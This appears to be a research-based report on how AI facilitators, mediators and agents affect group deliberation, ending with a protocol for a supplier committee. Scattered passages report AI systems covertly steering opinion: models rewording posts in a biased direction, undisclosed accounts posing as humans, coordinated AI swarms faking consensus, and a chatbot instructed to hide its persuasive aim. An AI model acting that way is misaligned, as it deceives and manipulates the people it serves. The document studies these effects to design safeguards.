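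Neither facilitator significantly raised agreement, which was already high, but allocations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The transcripts suggest how this could happen without the AI giving an opinion. Facilitators repeated the splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, and a number that one person had mentioned in passing became the one the group was considering.

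The analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but p-values below 0.001 are unlikely to come from the number of comparisons alone. Participants liked the facilitators, often because they made everyone feel included, even though the spread of speaking turns hardly changed and people took slightly fewer turns overall (14 per round instead of 15).

An AI can also shift a group's opinion by rewording people's messages. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* asked nine language models to improve people's posts while keeping their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, and one, for example, shifted them in favour of feminism. A model's own stated view only moderately predicted the direction of the shift (correlation 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed positive opinions but edited posts against it. Asking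 the committee's agent what it thinks of a supplier is therefore a poor test of how it will summarise other people's views of that supplier. Even small edits can move the group. As an invented example, suppose the people in the averaging model all start with a rating of 40 and keep a weight of 0.3 on it. A mediator that moved each message a tenth of the way towards 80 would bring the committee to nearly 48.

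The statement an AI mediator selects can also depend on its rule for combining people's opinions, and several rules are defensible. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that a mediator can count everyone equally or give extra weight to dissenters, and that an earlier version of their system could consider only the person who disagreed most.

Even neutral questions from an AI may affect when people make up their minds. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had people talk to an AI for seven minutes before a group discussion. The AI asked them to separate what they knew from what they assumed and to imagine the other side's reasoning, without arguing for any position. Across 391 groups of three, discussions held after the AI conversation scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those held after an irrelevant video,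 and 0.27 higher than those held after written reflection without AI. The same model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards habits it had encouraged, although the researchers checked them against another model and a sample of human judgments.

People who had talked to the AI changed their opinions mainly during the reflection, while the others changed theirs during the discussion. A trial that took its "before" ratings after people had talked to the AI would miss most of the change in those people's opinions. The committee should write down its ratings before anyone uses the agent.

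Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of steering in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, where separate groups often shifted in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" did not move significantly further that way (p = 0.15), but the estimate was positive, so a modest influence remains possible.

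### Better ideas, but fewer of them

A group can also lose variety in its ideas before its members start to agree, if they all get ideas from the same agent. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises studies from 2024 that found this pattern. In one, stories written with AI help were individually more creative but more similar to each other. In another, human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

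Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how variety changes as more people use the same agent. Their measure, D, is the average dissimilarity between two answers, or roughly the opposite of consensus strength. If a share x of people use the agent,

D = (1 − x)² × D(people) + x² × D(AI users) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between)

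The last term compares answers by people who work alone with answers by people who use the agent. It makes the effect less obvious than "more AI, less variety". Suppose people's answers differ by 0.6 on average, AI users' answers by 0.2, and answers from different sides by 0.7 (invented values):

| Share using the agent | Variety |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

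The first few AI users add something new, and later ones mostly repeat it. Variety rises at first only if AI-assisted answers differ from human answers more than human answers differ from each other.

In the experiment, people invented scientific hypotheses or wrote very short stories. As the share of AI users rose, quality rose and variety generally fell, most steeply when people copied the AI's answer. Variety fell less when people wrote a draft for the AI to finish or edited the AI's draft, but it was still lower than among people working alone. Combining more interactive work with agents that used a mixture of models and personas reduced the loss of variety.

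These people never met, so the narrowing came from the shared agent, not from discussion. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own experiment, since team members who talk can both inspire each other and conform. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) did study groups whose members responded to each other, and its mixed human–AI groups found good solutions faster than all-human or all-AI groups. Groups that combined two different language models also gained, but performed less well than the human–AI groups. That fits the formula, because members who differ from each other add variety. However, a group that finds one good solution quickly does not necessarily keep many under consideration. The committee could track the range of ideas it considers by counting the distinct concerns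 its members raise about a supplier, with and without the agent.

### Facts that only one member knows

Agreement is also a poor sign of quality if group members don't share what they each know. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which the best option becomes clear only when people combine facts that nobody else in the group has. Groups often fail these tasks because they keep discussing what everybody already knows.

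Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three such a task: choosing the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had four attributes that everyone could see and six that only one member knew. In a third of the groups, an AI facilitator wrote to everyone. In another third, each member had a private facilitator, and the remaining groups had none. The facilitators summarised, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate, but did not know the candidates' attributes or the right answer.

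| Facilitator | Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | Private facts revealed about that candidate, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| Private | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| Shared | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

The improvement is large, but only the shared facilitator clearly drew out more private facts. Groups with private facilitators did equally well while sharing hardly any more facts than groups without a facilitator, so something else must have helped them. It may have been a greater tendency to agree, since facilitated groups were far more likely to vote unanimously. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so a facilitator could raise the score by winning over a lone dissenter even if the other two members had been right all along. The share of groups that agreed on a *wrong* candidate would show whether the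 facilitators improved judgment or mainly produced unanimity.

An AI that takes part as a member has a less certain effect. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) compared 81 teams on a hidden-profile task. Teams with an AI member did better than all-human teams when the AI held the relevant knowledge centrally, but not when it had only part of it, as the people did. Some of the teams whose AI had partial knowledge mistrusted it or used its information badly. The better performance with a fully informed AI may owe little to teamwork, since people don't need to share facts that the AI already has.

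The supplier committee is closer to the second case, because its agent has the file but not what members have heard elsewhere. If the quiet member knows about a lawsuit, an agent that asks her what she has heard will probably help more than one that argues for 80.

### When the apparent public is software

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) warns that coordinated AI accounts could create the appearance of a grassroots consensus and steer public debate without people noticing. Chen and colleagues connect their experiment to this warning and describe their results as a measure of the conditions under which this becomes possible.

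That claims too much. Their participants earned money for matching random partners and had no prior opinion about a tangram. People online choose whom to follow, often hold firm views, and gain little by adopting a stranger's wording. Agents also made up three quarters of the group where they set the terms. A swarm would rarely reach that share of a whole platform, though it might in the replies to a single post. The group with eight stubborn agents came closest to testing a swarm, since accounts pursuing a set goal would not adapt to anyone. Those agents gained influence over ideas, but the group agreed less. Judging by that one group, a determined minority of agents may be better at disrupting consensus than at creating it.

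Other small-group results support parts of the warning. People in Yan and colleagues' groups could barely distinguish disguised agents from humans, and the undisclosed accounts on Reddit posed as ordinary users for months. But in Song and colleagues' experiment, five agreeing agents were no more persuasive than three, so a thousand accounts may have much less than a thousand times the effect of one. People's reluctance to adopt sentences that seem to come from an AI might also offer some protection, but only if they can recognise such sentences.

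The evidence for lasting effects comes from simulations in which De Marzo and colleagues tipped populations of AI agents by temporarily adding stubborn agents. Even among AI agents, the result depended on the topic, because a fake majority worked only where the underlying preference was weak. On renewable energy, a population of 50 returned to its original view after as many as 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed.

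Researchers still need to test whether a false impression of what others think changes what people privately believe, which is the step that makes the warning distinctive. They could build a closed discussion site for volunteers who know that some accounts may be AI, and randomly vary the share of replies each person sees from agents on one side. Participants would estimate how many others hold that side's view, and give their own private opinion at the same time and again some weeks later. If only the estimates changed, the agents would have created a false impression of consensus without changing private opinions, although people who wrongly believe they are outnumbered may still stop speaking up.

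## Setting the rules for an agent in a working group

If the trial goes well and the organisers keep the supplier committee's agent, they still have to decide what the members should know about it, when it speaks, how much it says and whether it takes a side. Researchers have tested some rules on these points in randomised experiments. Other rules are only suggestions, often made at the end of papers on other subjects.

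### Telling members which participant is the AI

In a text chat, people often can't tell who is an AI, as Yan and colleagues and *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) both found. Labeling the agent solves this problem but may not make it less persuasive.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults, who each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice that people saw differed:

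| Notice | Shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label for AI-generated content | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference, probably because 98–99% of people knew they had talked to an AI even without it. In a committee chat, where the other participants are human, people would learn more from a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier experiment in which dialogue was about as persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human, so the label's effect might be small there too.

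The full notice halved the shift in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The eight-week political experiment by Velez and colleagues suggested that such a notice would do little, because people noticed that a chatbot was openly trying to persuade them and their opinions still shifted a lot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is better evidence because they assigned the notice at random. But their notice also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, which would make most people suspicious. The committee's agent should have no such instructions, so an honest notice about it would probably have less effect.

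General warnings seem to be weaker. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner identifying it as AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but they remained about as sure that they were in the right, though an effect of up to a fifth of a standard deviation is still possible. The notice that worked in the other experiment named a specific position, which may be why it did better. However, the two experiments also differed in topic and in whether the chatbot agreed with people.

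Disclosure can also make people reject good advice. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people rate the same kind of content as less accurate when it has an AI label. Labels don't explain all of the dislike, though. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions, and could tell the two apart by their style even without labels. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment argued from facts and evidence, so the full notice may have led people to discount sound arguments along with weak ones. People who saw the full notice also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly.

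The two reliance rates would show this drawback. If disclosure only makes members more sceptical, they will keep their own right answers more often but switch to the agent's right answers less often. The best notice for the committee would probably identify the agent, who wrote its instructions and how it leaned in tests.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act doesn't prescribe a design for the notice.

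That paragraph doesn't exclude people at work, so it most likely covers an agent in a committee's chat, especially if the agent has a human name. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that sells the agent, but an organisation that builds an agent for its own staff may count as the provider. This is an interpretation of the text, not a court ruling. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so organisations should check the current official version.

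The American state bills that Ibrahim and colleagues cite concern companion chatbots, which are a long way from a purchasing committee.

The EU duty is to disclose what a system is, and a simple label is enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that regulators should also require disclosure of a persuasive system's purpose. They point to the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors.

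### First ratings before the agent speaks

If the agent speaks first, as it did on most decisions in Anthropic's trial with analysts, members may never form their own view. Asking each member for a private rating before the agent speaks prevents this.

The most direct evidence for having people answer first is still the experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, in which students yielded far less to a group of people when they wrote down their own answers beforehand. For AI advice, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing" made people think harder about the advice and reduced overreliance. But in most experiments on AI advice, including the one by Chiang and colleagues, everyone answers first, so they can't show the effect of answering first.

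Writing down a first rating can also make people too stubborn. In the averaging model, if doing so doubles the weight members give that rating, from 0.3 to 0.6, the committee settles at about 46 instead of 50. That result is more accurate if the supplier deserves 40, but less accurate if it deserves 80.

The agent should record its rating at the same time as everyone else, without seeing their ratings, because agents also tend to conform. Members who resent the extra step may type 50 to get it over with. Several 50s in a row would suggest this, and asking for one reason with each rating would make it harder to do.

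Lee and Lee propose a more active kind of friction. When opinions converge quickly or confidence rises, software would prompt members to justify their views or delay showing them how many agents agree. Lee and Lee did not test this. They expect it to add to people's workload, so they suggest using it only for high-stakes decisions.

### Both sides of the case

In the analysts' trial, the researchers thought the agent was influential because it argued for only one option. An obvious remedy is to have it argue for both. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise suggest answers that include several perspectives, but their experiment tested only labels, so the idea is still a proposal.

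The organisers could easily test this rule by giving each agent a random lean, as in the analysts' trial, and requiring half of the agents, chosen at random, to present the best case for the other option too. If the rule reduced the effect of the lean from 72 points to, say, 30, it would have worked. If the effect stayed near 72, people would be following the agent's preference even after hearing the alternative.

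An agent can also present both sides and still favour one, by giving it better arguments or putting it last. To check for this, someone who doesn't know which option the agent prefers could read its messages and guess. If they guess right in 18 cases out of 20, the advice isn't balanced.

Two-sided answers are longer, and they can mislead when the evidence points one way. If a supplier has lost its licence, the agent shouldn't spend half its message on reasons to sign the contract. The rule makes most sense for questions with more than one defensible answer, such as how many years of late deliveries to count.

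### The agent as dissenter

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view to keep the others from agreeing too soon. People often do this badly because they don't believe what they are saying, and their colleagues may resent them for it. An agent can take the role without risking friendships in the group.

In an early test by Chiang and colleagues, 120 groups predicted whether eight defendants would reoffend. Each group had advice from a prediction program, and most also had a devil's advocate that ran on GPT-3.5. The advocate challenged either the program's advice or the majority's opinion. In some groups it only asked opening questions, and in others it replied throughout the discussion.

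Of the four versions, only the one that challenged the program and kept replying significantly improved accuracy. It raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations, which is less than 7 percentage points, or about half a case out of eight. With a p-value of 0.047 and four versions to compare, this improvement could easily be due to chance. Challenging the majority had no significant effect.

The same version had drawbacks. Groups that used it wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate. Their members also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4), although their decisions were the most accurate. An agent that keeps finding fault may lower people's opinions of each other as well as of the agent.

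In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied groups in which dissent is risky. Each of the 12 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. The seniors would also decide whether the junior got a bonus. In some discussions, an AI gently questioned the emerging majority view after every eight messages. Satisfaction with the process was 5.6 out of 7 with the AI and 5.1 without it, and satisfaction with the decision was 5.9 with it and 5.3 without. Psychological safety and workload did not differ significantly.

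Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a feature that *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) had proposed. The junior could send an objection privately to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. Because the AI also made objections of its own, nobody could tell which ones came from the junior. This should have made dissent safer, but juniors felt worse:

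| Juniors' average rating, 1 to 7 | No AI | AI objects | AI objects and relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Interviews suggest this happened because everyone knew the messages came from an AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors then watched their ideas fail and couldn't defend them as their own. Labeling messages as AI-written protects people from an agent's bad arguments, but here it also led them to dismiss a colleague's objection.

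The later of these two papers apparently includes the earlier one's 12 groups, so they are not independent tests. In both, juniors' average safety score with the objecting AI is 4.08, with a standard deviation of 2.15. Each AI condition therefore had only 12 juniors, but the "No AI" column covers all 24, which makes safety look as if it fell slightly when the AI objected. In the earlier paper, the same juniors' average rose from 3.67 without the AI to 4.08 with it.

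Neither paper can show that the decisions got better, because the tasks had no right answer. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that research on AI devil's advocates concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. The experiments with juniors are an exception, and one of their tasks, choosing a contractor, closely resembles the committee's work. For decisions like that, the evidence is that an AI that objects can make people more satisfied.

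The facilitators that Córdova and colleagues tested improved accuracy the most, but playing devil's advocate was only one of their three jobs, so we can't tell how much the objections contributed. Members of groups with a facilitator also posted about 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate than members of groups without one, so the objections didn't prevent agreement.

How the agent dissents probably matters. In Yan and colleagues' film-plot groups, blunt contrarian agents lowered psychological safety, but gentle questions did no detectable harm. The committee's agent already disagrees with four people, so it doesn't need to challenge the majority. It would be better for it to question its own rating of 80, which is closer to the one version that helped in 2024. If members stop answering its objections, the role has become a formality and the committee should drop it.

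### How much the agent may say

Limiting the agent's words should make it less persuasive, since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to match the length and speed of their responses. A limit may also leave people more room to respond to each other, but the only evidence for that is a correlation from 16 student teams.

Researchers have set agents to speak either at fixed intervals or when a message seems useful. The AI in the senior–junior groups spoke after every eight messages, which gives four people time to speak twice each. The researchers did not compare this with other intervals, and one junior complained about having to wait eight turns to get a point across. Córdova and colleagues had a model score, from 0 to 100, how useful a summary, a prompt or an objection would be, and the facilitator spoke only if the best score was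 above 70. If someone posted in the meantime, the software discarded the facilitator's message and started again. Groups with these facilitators exchanged about as many messages as groups without one and reported no greater workload.

They also compared a shared facilitator that wrote to the whole group with private ones that wrote to each member separately. People rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some disliked getting different messages than their teammates got. The committee's agent should therefore write to the whole group.

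Under a strict limit, the agent may leave out something important. If members learn after the vote that the file contained a relevant fact, the limit was too strict. Letting the agent correct factual errors at any time would reduce this risk.

### How many agents

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. When predicting a person's income, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. For the outcome of speed dates, the figures were about 68% and 64%. Three advisers did not significantly help people predict reoffending, and five were not significantly better than one on any task.

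When the three advisers agreed, people followed them much more, whether they were right or wrong. On the income task:

| | All three agree | One disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| People switch when the majority is right and they are wrong | 90% | 46% |
| People keep their answer when they are right and the majority is wrong | 21% | 60% |

The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Part of the difference may come from the cases themselves, because whether the advisers agreed depended on the case and was not randomly assigned. Relying somewhat more on advisers that agree is also sensible, since they are more likely to be right.

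These people decided alone, so the results apply only loosely to a committee. Adding a third agent might improve a committee's predictions a little, but its members would find it harder to resist a mistake that the agents share. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agreement was also lower in the group where agents made up a third of the participants, though the experiment had only one group for each share of agents.

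If the committee wants a second opinion, it should come from a different company's model with partly different documents. The committee would then have to test a second agent before every change, which takes time. Lee and Lee suggest showing people which sources the agents share, and preventing an agent from changing its position only because another agent has. Both ideas fit the evidence on correlated errors, but Lee and Lee tested neither in their experiment. If two agents have agreed on every supplier for a year, the second one is probably not worth keeping.

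### Recording which choices followed the agent's advice

Members can't reliably report how much an agent influenced them, so the committee needs a record. For each choice, including choices of method, it is enough to record in one line who proposed it, who took a side first, whether anyone asked for alternatives, and what the committee did.

Keeping the record takes someone's time, and members may speak less freely if they think a manager will read it. If one person fills in every line the next morning, the record shows only what that person remembers.

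Ding and colleagues went further and had their chatbot act on such a record when users seemed to trust it too much or too little. They designed it to respond sooner when the stakes were higher, but in the logs of 144 steps from 15 sessions, it didn't. They also designed it to respond to excessive trust with explanations, although corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases they observed. Six cases are weak evidence, but the chatbot's failure to respond sooner is a good reason to test any threshold on old records before relying on it.

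### A one-page protocol for the supplier committee

This protocol combines the best-supported rules. Its numbers are all invented, and an organisation should replace them with figures from its own trial.

**Before the meeting**

- Ask the agent for its rating ten times, in several wordings.
- Post a notice that names the agent, says who wrote its instructions and reports how it leaned in tests.
- Have each member privately record a rating and one reason. The agent records its own rating without seeing theirs.

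**During the meeting**

- Each member first tells the others what they know about the supplier, especially anything that isn't in the file.
- The agent then gives the best case for and against the supplier in 150 words and lists the documents it used.
- After that, it speaks only to answer a question, to correct a factual error, or to raise one objection to its own rating before the vote.
- One member keeps the record of choices.

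**After the meeting**

- Members privately give a final rating and answer a short questionnaire, with separate questions about their colleagues and the agent.
- When delivery results arrive, the organisers add them to the record.
- Twice a year, the committee judges 20 closed contracts as practice cases, and it holds one ordinary meeting without the agent.

| What to check | When to act | What to change |
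|---|---|---|
| The agent's ratings in different wordings | They differ by more than 10 points | Keep it out of the meeting until someone fixes its instructions |
| The agent's share of the words (an equal share is 20%) | Above 25% in two meetings in a row | Halve its word limit |
| Practice cases where only the agent is wrong | Members follow it in more than 40% | Show them its past errors before each meeting |
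| Practice cases where only the agent is right | Members follow it in fewer than 40% | Have it show its evidence, and check whether the notice is too alarming |
| Psychological safety, from 1 to 7 | Half a point below its usual level in two meetings in a row | Stop the agent's objections |
| Distinct concerns that people raise | A third fewer than before the agent joined | Give people more time before it speaks |
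| Length of the meeting | 25% longer, with no better results on practice cases | Drop the rule that takes the most time |

Some thresholds must be met at two meetings in a row because results from only four people are noisy. Suppose each member's safety score varies from meeting to meeting with a standard deviation of one point, independently of the others. The committee's average then has a standard deviation of half a point, so by chance it will be at least half a point below its usual level in about one meeting in six. The chance of this happening at two given meetings in a row is only about one in forty.

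The practice cases have a similar problem. If members are right 70% of the time and the agent 80%, and their errors are independent, each member will see about three cases in 20 where only the agent is wrong. Four members would together provide only about 11 such cases, so the organisers should combine two or three rounds before acting on that threshold. If a meeting crosses several thresholds at once, the organisers should change one rule at a time, because otherwise they won't know which change helped.
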